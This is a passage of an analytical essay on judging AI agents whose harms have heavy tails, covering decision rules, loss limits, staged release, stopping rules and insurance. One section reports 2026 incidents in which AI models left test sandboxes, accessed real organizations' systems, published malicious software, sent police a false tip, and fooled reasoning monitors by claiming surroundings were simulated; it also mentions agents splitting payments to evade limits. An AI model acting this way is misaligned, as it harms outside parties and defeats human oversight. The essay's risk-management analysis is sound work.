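| Expected utility, logarithmic | +0.8 | +0.97 | agent |
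| Expected utility, γ = 2 | +0.8 | −16 | steady |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1%, no higher than 100 | 0 | 300 | steady |
| Chance of bankruptcy in a year, no higher than 1% | 0 | 1.7% | steady |
| Lowest chance of ruin first | 0 | 1.7% | steady |

Maximizing expected value makes sense when many independent results add up and no single loss stops the series. The total then tends toward the average times the number of decisions, so a system with a lower average eventually produces a lower total. But the agent has an advantage over the steady system only if the tail index of its harms is above 1.185, and a trial of a million decisions could not establish that it is.

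Expected utility counts an extra unit as worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. The usual formula for the utility of an amount c is c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ln c at γ = 1, where γ is risk aversion (η in Weitzman's model). The table converts each result into the certain gain per decision that the owner would value equally.

Raising γ from 1 to 2 reverses the choice because it gives more weight to bankruptcy, which the agent causes about once in 58 million decisions. Under logarithmic utility (γ = 1), falling to 1 percent of the fund is as bad as losing 4.6 times the fund, with every unit valued at what it is worth now. With γ = 2, it is as bad as losing 99 times the fund, which is equivalent to an average loss of 17 units per decision. The result also depends on how much of the fund remains after bankruptcy. If the owner kept 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the agent's value under logarithmic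 utility would fall to +0.57, and the steady system would be the better choice under that utility too.

A limit on expected shortfall (the average loss within the worst stated fraction of cases) or on the chance of catastrophe is easier to explain because it doesn't require a utility function. Someone still has to choose the limit, though, and a system just over it fails however large its gains. A limit on the chance of catastrophe also ignores how far losses go beyond the threshold, and firms can satisfy it by splitting up. If ten firms, each with its own funds of 10 million, each used the agent for 100,000 decisions a year, each would have a 0.17 percent chance of bankruptcy and would pass. The chance that the agent bankrupts at least one of them would still be 1.7 percent.

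One rule puts avoiding ruin ahead of any gain, because a ruined owner can't collect later gains and small risks add up. A 1.7 percent chance of bankruptcy each year becomes 16 percent over ten years and 50 percent over forty. Taken literally, though, the rule would reject any gain to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin. It also gives no guidance when every option carries some risk, as is often true of both accepting and refusing a medical treatment. To be workable, the rule must allow risks below some threshold, which makes it a limit on the chance of catastrophe. This version seems the most practical for an evaluator, provided the limit covers everyone using the system over its whole period of use.

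### Losses that compound

Expected value is especially misleading when gains and losses compound. If a gamble multiplies a person's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chance, the mean result is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5 percent a round. But one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5 percent a round.

After 100 rounds, mean wealth is 132 times the starting amount, while the median gambler has half of one percent of the starting amount. About 14 percent of gamblers are ahead, and only about 1 percent have as much as the mean. After 1,000 rounds, about one gambler in 7,000 is ahead. Although no single round has an extreme outcome, multiplying the returns from each round produces a roughly lognormal distribution, with nearly all of the expected value in a few lucky runs.

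The gambler can fix this by staking only part of their wealth. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* describes the Kelly criterion, as the 2023 paper *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* sets it out, as a formula for the best share of wealth to bet when the odds are known. The gambler chooses the share f that maximizes the expected logarithm of the growth in wealth, which here is

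½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f).

The gambler's wealth grows fastest in the long run, by about 0.6 percent a round, when the share staked each round is f = 0.25. At f = 0.5 long-run growth is zero. Above that, the gambler will almost certainly lose nearly everything eventually, even though expected wealth keeps rising with the stake.

The Kelly criterion would rule out the invented agent for an owner without bankruptcy protection. The criterion maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, which is minus infinity if there is any chance of losing the whole fund. The agent's losses have no maximum, so that chance always exists. Only a reliable cap on losses could change this.

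The physicist Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann argue in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) that an expected value averages over many parallel copies of a gambler, which no real person has. They propose judging a gamble by how fast wealth grows over time, without any utility function. When gains multiply, this gives the same answer as logarithmic utility. When gains add up, it recommends maximizing expected value. Peters argues in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) that the logarithm in the first case is not a utility, because it comes from the multiplication and not from anyone's psychology.

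There is some evidence that people take about as much risk as would make their wealth grow fastest. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) gave people gambles that changed their wealth by either a fixed amount or a percentage. They became more cautious when the changes were percentages, close to the level that would maximize growth.

Many economists were unimpressed by Peters's work. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) rejected his criticism of their field in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, and their university's summary attributed his work to elementary misunderstandings. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023), by a coeditor of an economics journal, argues that Peters never defines the economic problem he is trying to solve.

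The main weakness in Peters's argument is the step from "almost certainly ends up richer" to "should choose". Over 100 rounds, a gambler who stakes everything beats the Kelly gambler only 4 percent of the time, but has a mean final wealth of 132 times the starting amount, compared with 3.5 times for the Kelly gambler. Someone whose goal required a huge sum might reasonably take that chance. Expected utility theory allows such preferences, and the argument from growth over time doesn't rule them out. Peters and expected utility theorists mostly agree on the mathematics, since maximizing growth is the same as maximizing expected utility with one particular utility function.

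For an evaluator, the useful question in the dispute is whether losses compound. If 1,000 gamblers share their wealth equally after each round, their common fund grows by almost 5 percent a round, because the numbers of wins and losses are nearly equal each time. Expected value is then a good guide. But pooling works only if the losses are independent. If all 1,000 gamblers rely on copies of one AI model with a shared flaw, they may all lose in the same round.

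### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Expected value also allows a tiny chance of an enormous gain to outweigh a large, certain gain. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and its most prominent defender is Wilkinson. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) accepts that fanaticism seems wrong but argues that the alternatives are worse.

One of his arguments assumes that the choice between two gambles should stay the same if all the payoffs are multiplied by the same number. Anyone who accepts this and rejects fanaticism must sometimes prefer a trivial gain to a vast one that is only very slightly less likely. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper adds that the person would then need impossibly precise probabilities to know which option was better.

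Another argument against limiting how much total value can count concerns ancient Egypt. Under such a limit, the worth of an extra benefit depends on how close the world already is to the limit. People deciding what to do today might then need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived, even though no decision today can affect that. Other philosophers have challenged this argument, and Wilkinson defends it in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

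Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure thing, however good, for a tiny chance of something good enough. A timid theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

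A chain of trades shows why. Someone with a certain good outcome is offered a 99.9 percent chance of a vastly better one. That looks like a good trade, and so does the next one, which again cuts the probability by a thousandth and vastly increases the prize. After 10,000 such trades, the person has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting anything. They must accept that final gamble over the original certainty, refuse one of the trades, or give up the assumption that if each trade is an improvement, the last gamble is better than the original outcome.

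A common response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. This blocks the final gamble, but the result depends on whether decisions are assessed one at a time or together. If the owner ignores losses with less than a 1 in 1 million chance per decision, the invented agent's net value appears to be +3. Yet over a year of a million decisions, the chance of at least one loss above 1.6 million is 14 percent, which is too large to ignore. Ignoring small probabilities may also change less than its supporters hope. According to a summary of *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Petra Kosonen argues that it would not defeat longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most.

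Christian Tarsney offers a way to justify maximizing expected value in many cases without accepting fanaticism. It relies on stochastic dominance, a principle that nearly everyone accepts. One option dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some. Neither a sure gain nor a long shot normally dominates the other. But the world's total value also depends on many things outside the decision, and adding that background uncertainty to both options can make the long shot dominant.

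Suppose the background value follows a distribution with exponential tails on both sides and a scale b. A gamble with probability p of gaining v then dominates a certain gain of s whenever

p(1 − e^(−v/b)) ≥ 1 − e^(−s/b).

If b is large compared with v and s, this is approximately pv ≥ s, the expected-value rule. For example, a 1 in 500 chance of gaining 1,000 dominates a certain gain of 1 when b is 1,000, but not when b is 100. The left side can never exceed p, so p must be at least about s/b, however large v is. With b = 1,000, a one-in-a-million chance of any gain never dominates a certain gain of 1.

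The argument works only if the background has heavy enough tails, so it fails if the background is normally distributed. It also can't justify choosing an agent whose harm tail is heavier than the background's. Because it considers only total value, it doesn't help an owner who wants to avoid bankruptcy. Tarsney does not claim that people must be fanatical. A summary of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes a middle position on which either choice is permissible.

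An evaluator has a more practical reason to distrust such gambles. No feasible trial can distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous gain from no chance at all, so the estimate will depend on a model. A modest error in that model could matter far more than the choice between these theories.

### Who gains and who pays

All of these rules add up gains and losses regardless of whom they affect. In the example, the owner can't lose more than the fund, so other people bear any loss beyond it, which averages 0.87 units per decision. The agent is therefore worth +1.87 per decision to the owner but only +1 to everyone combined. If large harms were 50% more common, the total would fall to −0.5, but the owner would still expect a profit of 0.8 per decision and so would have a reason to keep using the agent.

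Compensation could correct this if the harm is financial and the owner can pay, but the largest losses are the most likely to exceed the owner's means, and nobody can compensate a person who has died. Consent matters more when full compensation is impossible, and it is most convincing when the people who bear the risk understand it, can refuse it, and are the ones who stand to gain.

Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis sold as Tysabri, comes close to meeting those conditions. It reduced relapses by about 68 percent compared with a placebo, according to *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk* (Temple, 2014), a presentation by an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA approved it in November 2004. Three months later, the manufacturer withdrew it because trial patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that usually causes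 death or severe disability.

A review found three cases among about 3,000 patients. In March 2006 an advisory committee heard from patients who knew the drug could kill them and still strongly wanted it back. The committee voted unanimously for its return. The patients who testified may not have been typical, but they had good reasons for wanting the drug, since they had a disabling disease and few other treatments.

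The drug returned in June 2006 with restrictions that the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* sets out. Doctors could prescribe it only through a special program, mainly to patients for whom other treatments had failed, and never alongside other drugs that affect the immune system. Patients had to discuss the risks with a doctor, have a brain scan before treatment, and return for regular checks.

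The original estimate of the risk proved too low. Three cases in 3,000 patients gives a rate of 1 per 1,000, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.9. By February 2024 the worldwide rate was 3.43 per 1,000, according to *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025). The interval accounted for chance but not for how long patients took the drug. The patients in the early cases had all taken it for more than two years, and few others had yet done so.

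Doctors also learned from continued use which patients were at higher risk. In 2006 nobody could predict who would develop PML, but doctors can now test for antibodies to the virus that causes it. Glenn and colleagues cite a risk of 1 in 10,000 for patients who test negative, compared with 1 in 113 for those with high antibody levels who have taken natalizumab for two to four years. They also report PML survival of 70 percent or more. It is less clear how much the restrictions themselves achieved. In *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, an FDA presentation, Katz praises the program for supplying up-to-date figures but ends by asking whether it really helps.

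Accepting the risk was reasonable in 2006 but would be less so for many patients now, because newer drugs have similar benefits and a far lower risk of PML. The case also differs from most uses of AI agents, where the person who runs the agent benefits and a stranger may be harmed without being asked.

### When failures are cheap

Mathematics is one area where AI's rare successes can justify many failures. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November 2026 with the company's Claude models.

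Most attempts still fail. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given its model. The paper puts the computing cost of each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same as successful ones, each success cost about $1,100 to $11,000. That is very little for a problem mathematicians had been unable to solve. At least three of the results are at the level of a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics.

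This calculation requires knowing the number of failures. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results, it put the cost of each at under $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

Low cost would not be enough if nobody could tell a correct proof from a wrong one. Let q be the chance that an answer is right, V the value of a right answer, c the cost of an attempt, D the damage from relying on a wrong answer, and k the share of wrong answers that checking catches. The expected value of an attempt is

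qV − c − (1 − q)(1 − k)D.

If 9.3 percent of answers are right and nobody checks them, V must be nearly ten times D for an attempt to be worthwhile, even if attempts are free. If checking catches 99 percent of the wrong answers, V needs to be only about a tenth of D.

In mathematics, k is close to 1 and D is small. Of the 372 results, 42 percent came with a complete proof that a computer can check. OpenAI withdrew three others and repaired fourteen. Those mistakes took up some mathematicians' time but did no lasting damage.

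The gains are harder to value than the costs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he expects some of the ideas would lead to one once people understood them. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release on grounds of consent, objecting that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson disagrees with the group, and its complaint doesn't seem a strong reason to withhold a proof. But it is a reminder that failures that cost a company little can still burden the people who have to read the results.

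The same reasoning fails when a wrong answer can do irreversible harm and nobody can check it first. Suppose an AI argues that a more capable successor is safe to release. If the only real test is to release it, k is close to zero, and D could be enormous. Trying again increases the risk. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing permanent harm, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of causing it at least once.

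### How much risk growth could justify

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applies expected utility to the largest version of this trade, in which AI speeds up economic growth but might cause human extinction. In his first model, each year of using the AI raises consumption by g = 10 percent and carries a δ = 1 percent chance of extinction. Society should continue as long as

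δ × v(c) ≤ g,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American it is about 6, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. Society should therefore stop once v(c) reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on γ. With logarithmic utility, v(c) reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, v(c) reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57 percent, which takes 4.5 years and carries a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society should stop immediately in both cases, because v(c) starts at 6, and 2 percent of 6 is already more than 10 percent.

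In Jones's second model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts the AI, and the model gives the highest risk at which adoption is still worthwhile. In some versions, the AI also cuts the death rate from other causes from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year. In others, it makes consumption infinite immediately.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
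|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption is worth so little at γ = 2 because utility then has a maximum, and the average American already has six-sevenths of it. Ordinary growth would eventually provide about half of the remaining seventh, so infinite consumption would add only about one-fourteenth of the maximum, or 7.1 percent.

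This limit does not apply to the gains from longer lives. In the model, halving the death rate makes the future worth a third more to the people living in it, which alone would justify a 25 percent risk. When the model discounts the future less, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI only raises consumption, but rises to 91 percent if AI also halves the death rate.

These percentages aren't estimates of how much risk to take. Jones describes the extinction rates in the first model as made up, and he leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer, which might keep most of the gain and remove much of the risk. His model also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people would disagree, since extinction leaves no survivors to rebuild.

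People would also choose different risks for themselves. Suppose γ is 2 and the yearly risk is 2 percent. The average American would want to stop the AI at once, but somebody with half as much to spend would want it to run for another 5.4 years, at a total risk of about 10 percent. Unlike two patients deciding whether to take natalizumab, they can't each choose their own level of risk, and nobody would be left to compensate if the gamble failed.

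## Limiting losses and watching the system after release

People who disagree about how much risk to accept can sometimes avoid having to agree by making the worst losses smaller. Suppose permissions or spending limits prevent the invented agent from losing more than 1 million units on any one decision. By the formula for capped means, its expected harm per decision falls from 3 units to 1.6 if α is 1.2, and from 5.5 to 1.8 if α is 1.1. Its net value rises from +1 to +2.4 in the first case and from −1.5 to +2.2 in the second. Because the limit makes the two results so similar, the evaluator hardly needs to know which α is right. Without the limit, telling them apart would take about 58 million decisions.

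With the limit, net value also stays positive under much heavier tails. Across the values of α that a trial of a million decisions cannot rule out, it ranges from just above zero at α = 0.5 to +3 at α = 1.9. Whether net value is positive then depends mainly on how often large harms occur, which is much easier to measure than α. At α = 1.2, the agent breaks even if about one decision in 41,000 causes a large harm.

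### What a limit costs in rare gains

A spending limit may restrict gains as well as losses. In this table, no single decision can gain or lose more than the limit.

| Limit | Gains given up per decision | Net value, α = 1.2 | Net value, α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | +1.0 | −1.5 |
| 10 million | 0.02 | +1.8 | +1.4 |
| 1 million | 0.06 | +2.3 | +2.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | +3.3 | +3.3 |
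| 1,000 | 2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |

The best limit is the amount that gains and losses are equally likely to exceed, which is about 21,500 units for this agent. Raising the limit above that amount adds more expected harm than expected gain.

Real limits can reduce benefits by more than this, because they may block a valuable task completely. At α = 1.2, capping losses at 1 million prevents 1.4 units of harm per decision, so the limit is worth having unless it removes more than 46 percent of the value of the large gains. How much value it removes depends on the task. An AI system can prove a theorem without access to a bank account, but an agent that negotiates contracts can't do much without the power to commit money.

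### Limits that fail when they matter most

A limit that usually works may still fail in the worst cases. Suppose a limit of 1 million holds unless the loss would have exceeded 100 million. At α = 1.2, it works about 250 of every 251 times it is needed, but the failures remove nearly half of its benefit. If it failed equally often but at random, it would lose less than half a percent of its benefit. If α is 1 or less and the limit can fail, the expected harm is infinite unless something else stops the loss.

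There are good reasons to expect the limits to fail in the worst cases. An agent that can't finish its task within the limits may look for a way around them, for instance by splitting one large payment into many small ones. Several AI models did something similar in 2026, when they reached real computer systems during tests.

### The 2026 test incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), says Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

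In two of the three incidents, the model turned to real systems after it had trouble reaching its simulated target. One model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

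Detection was slow. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found it on July 24. The two organizations it managed to contact had not noticed anything. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January. It had found this one only in August because its first search missed a set of transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

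Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had ended. Sampling is a poor way to find rare harms. If a company reviewed 1 percent of its transcripts, it would have about a 6 percent chance of seeing even one of six bad runs.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers milder cases in which Claude submitted forms on real websites and worked around access restrictions, with minimal impact. In one case, on July 18, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police website marked the tip as spam, and the police did not learn of it until Anthropic told them 81 days later.

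Anthropic responded by cutting off internet access for all its internal evaluations. Europa Press's *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) quotes the company as saying this will last until it confirms that its safeguards and monitoring can stop such behavior. The suspension should prevent most repeats, but tests without live websites may show less about how a model behaves on them.

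These incidents are hard to turn into a failure rate. The first three involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic reviewed. Adding the fourth incident and dividing by all 481 million transcripts gives about 1 in 69 million, but in most of those transcripts the model had no comparable opportunity to do harm. In a separate test, for which AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21 percent), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). None of these figures is the rate in ordinary use, where Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely because nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack.

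Extra layers of defense help less if the same thing can defeat several of them. Two layers that each fail 1 time in 100 will both fail 1 time in 10,000 if they are independent, but as often as 1 time in 100 if they share a weakness. Anthropic found that its new live monitors would reliably catch the behavior in these incidents. But monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that concerns Anthropic most, because they accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

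### Exposure and shared failures

Wider use produces more harms and larger ones. An organization that uses the invented agent without limits for 10 million decisions a year should expect about 100 large harms, the largest typically near 2.3 million units. With 100 million decisions, it should expect about 1,000, the largest typically near 16 million units. At α = 0.9, the largest loss would grow faster than use, becoming about 13 times as big when use grows tenfold.

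These figures assume that harms are independent. Suppose 10,000 customers each run a copy of one model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing 100,000 units. Their expected total loss is 1 million units a year, whether or not the losses are independent. If the losses are independent, the yearly total is usually close to 1 million and exceeds 2.5 million in fewer than one year in 50,000. If all the losses come from one shared defect, the customers lose nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and 1 billion units in the other year.

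A limit of 1 million on each loss does nothing here, because every individual loss is 100,000. The developer also needs a limit on total losses across all copies, and a way to stop them all quickly. If the copies together make 10,000 decisions an hour and people need an hour to respond, a limit of 10,000 units per decision still allows a total loss of 100 million.

Shared causes also reduce how much an evaluator can learn from a count of failures. The four incidents in Anthropic's September report involved seven runs, but four of those runs attacked the same target, and one outside partner had built all the test environments. If the six runs found in July were independent, the 95% interval for the failure rate would be about 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000. But they may be closer to a single observation of one faulty setup, and an evaluator can infer little from that about how often another serious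 fault will occur.

### Releasing a system in stages

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have released some models, including Mythos Preview, to selected partners first. A small release helps only if the developer can learn from it before expanding it. Each limit in the following possible plan for the invented agent applies to gains as well as losses.

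| Stage | Limit per decision | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | no real losses | large harms rarer than 1 in 10,000 |
| Pilot | 10,000 | large harms rarer than 1 in 33,000 |
| Limited release | 100,000 | sizes of about 100 attempted losses |
| Wide release | 1 million | continued monitoring |

In the pilot, expected harm is at most 10,000/10,000 = 1 unit per decision, compared with gains of about 3.4. In the limited release, it is at most about 3 units, compared with gains of 3.8. These bounds hold for any α because they are calculated as if every large harm reached the limit.

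The same reasoning can't justify the wide release, because the bound there would be about 30 units. The evaluator therefore needs evidence about severity. Collecting 100 attempted losses would take about 10 million decisions, and with that many the evaluator could typically place α between 0.96 and 1.44. Even if α were 0.96 and the harm rate were at the top of its own 95% interval, expected harm under the 1 million limit would be about 2.6 units per decision.

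Each stage should also have a limit on total losses, since the bound on average harm does not cover a shared defect.

### Stopping rules for continuous checking

A developer will want to check the results constantly, but ordinary significance tests assume a single check. With normally distributed data, testing at the 5 percent level on five equally spaced occasions raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14 percent, and 20 occasions raise it to 25 percent. A likelihood ratio avoids this problem. Let p₀ be an acceptable rate of large harms, 1 in 100,000, and let p₁ be a dangerous one, 1 in 10,000. After k harms in n decisions,

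L = (p₁/p₀)^k × [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^(n−k) ≈ 10^k × e^(−0.00009n).

Each harm multiplies L by 10, and every 10,000 harmless decisions reduce it by 59 percent. Ville's inequality guarantees that if the true rate is p₀ or lower, L has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone checks.

The developer should therefore pause the release when L reaches 20. This happens if a second harm occurs within the first 18,000 decisions, a third within the first 43,000 or a fourth within the first 69,000. An agent that causes harm at the dangerous rate would trigger a pause after about 27,000 decisions on average.

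The developer can use the same ratio to decide when to expand. If L falls to 1/20, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 1 in 10,000. This takes 33,300 decisions if no harm occurs, and each harm adds another 25,600. The rule of three requires 30,000 decisions without a harm for the same conclusion, so being able to check at any time takes only about 11 percent more data.

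For the next threshold, 1 in 33,000, the developer needs 150,000 decisions if none causes harm, and each harm adds 55,000 to that total. An agent whose true harm rate is 1 in 100,000 would take about 330,000 decisions on average to pass.

These guarantees hold only if decisions are independent and the system does not change. The count should restart with each new model version, although a strong record from the old version may justify a shorter pilot. A developer should also pause immediately after any loss that exceeds a limit, even if L has not reached 20, because the plan's calculations no longer apply.

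### Near misses and severe events

A limit hides information about the tail. If a limit of 200,000 stops a loss that would have been 900,000, the record shows only 200,000. The five large harms used earlier to illustrate the Hill estimator gave α = 0.83. With a limit of 200,000, the same calculation gives 1.16, so the tail looks lighter. The developer should record how much the agent tried to spend as well as how much it lost.

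The developer should also record unauthorized actions that happened to cause no damage. The false police tip did little harm because a website marked it as spam, so the limited harm is not evidence that the model won't send another.

Rerunning an agent from the point just before a near miss can show how much luck was involved. In one of the July incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When Anthropic reran it from points in that transcript, the model usually continued the attack. A record of only the original run's outcome would have made the model look much safer than the reruns did.

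Near-miss reports should normally lead to an investigation rather than an automatic pause, because staff will have a reason not to file them if every report stops the release. A fall in reports may mean either safer behavior or less reporting.

After a severe event, the developer should:

1. Pause the affected uses and check whether other copies share the fault.
2. Search old records for similar events, including records that earlier searches left out.
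3. Re-estimate the harm rate and α with the new event included at full size.
4. Test the repaired system on new versions of the situation that caused the failure.
5. Return to an earlier stage if the new estimates no longer support the current one.

One event can change the estimate of α a lot. Adding a loss of 20 million to the same five harms lowers it from 0.83 to 0.50. The estimated rate also needs a small correction if the developer recalculates it because the kth harm has just occurred. In that case k/n is too high on average, and (k − 1)/n is better once there have been several harms.

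Tests based on a past failure may not reveal the next one. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehavior as severe as the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic has since built a simulation of the kind of task that led to the incident. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. The newer models did clearly better, but the scenario was already known, and they acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

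### Long quiet periods

Confidence should rise slowly during a quiet period. Suppose a developer begins with an estimated harm rate of 1 in 100,000, based on a prior equivalent to 100,000 decisions without a harm. Another 100,000 harmless decisions would halve the estimate. The next two halvings would take 200,000 and then 400,000 more. A single harm would then double the estimate, returning it to its level before the last 400,000 decisions.

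Late detection makes a quiet period even less informative. If harms take an average of 90 days to come to light, with exponentially distributed delays, 180 days without a detected harm provide only as much evidence as about 102 days would with immediate detection. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests would have looked free of such incidents in early July 2026, although all seven runs in its September report may already have happened by then. A quiet period of any length provides no data on α.

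### Legal thresholds and reporting deadlines

Some laws now define severe AI harm by its size. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving certain dangerous uses or behaviors of a model. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours.

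Both deadlines depend on the developer knowing about the incident, so neither would have helped much with a January incident that Anthropic didn't discover until August. Many informative failures also fall below the legal thresholds. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and no deaths or injuries were reported in the 2026 test incidents.

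A record that contained only billion-dollar losses would be almost useless for estimating a tail. If losses above $1 million have α = 1.2, only about 1 in 4,000 of them exceeds $1 billion. To estimate the risk of a catastrophe, regulators would also need reports of near misses and much smaller losses.

### What insurance can cover

An insurer can cover an AI agent without determining how heavy its harm tail is, as long as the policy limits each payment. For the invented agent, a policy that pays at most 1 million units per loss has expected claims of 1.6 units per decision at α = 1.2 and 1.8 at α = 1.1. The uninsured part averages 1.4 units per decision at α = 1.2 and 3.7 at α = 1.1. An affordable policy is weak evidence that the largest losses are tolerable, because the owner or the victims still bear the part above the limit.

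Insurers usually reduce risk by pooling many independent policies, but this can fail when tails are very heavy. For a power-law tail with tail exponent α, pooling N policies multiplies the chance that the average loss exceeds some very large amount by about N^(1−α). With 10,000 policies, that factor is 0.16 at α = 1.2, so pooling helps. At α = 0.9 it is 2.5, so pooling makes an extreme average loss more likely.

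A shared defect is a problem for an insurer even when each customer's loss is small. In the example with 10,000 customers, premiums equal to the expected loss would bring in 1 million units a year, and the defect would cost 1 billion. The insurer could limit its total payments for any one cause, but customers would then be uninsured for most of the loss in the year they all needed to claim.
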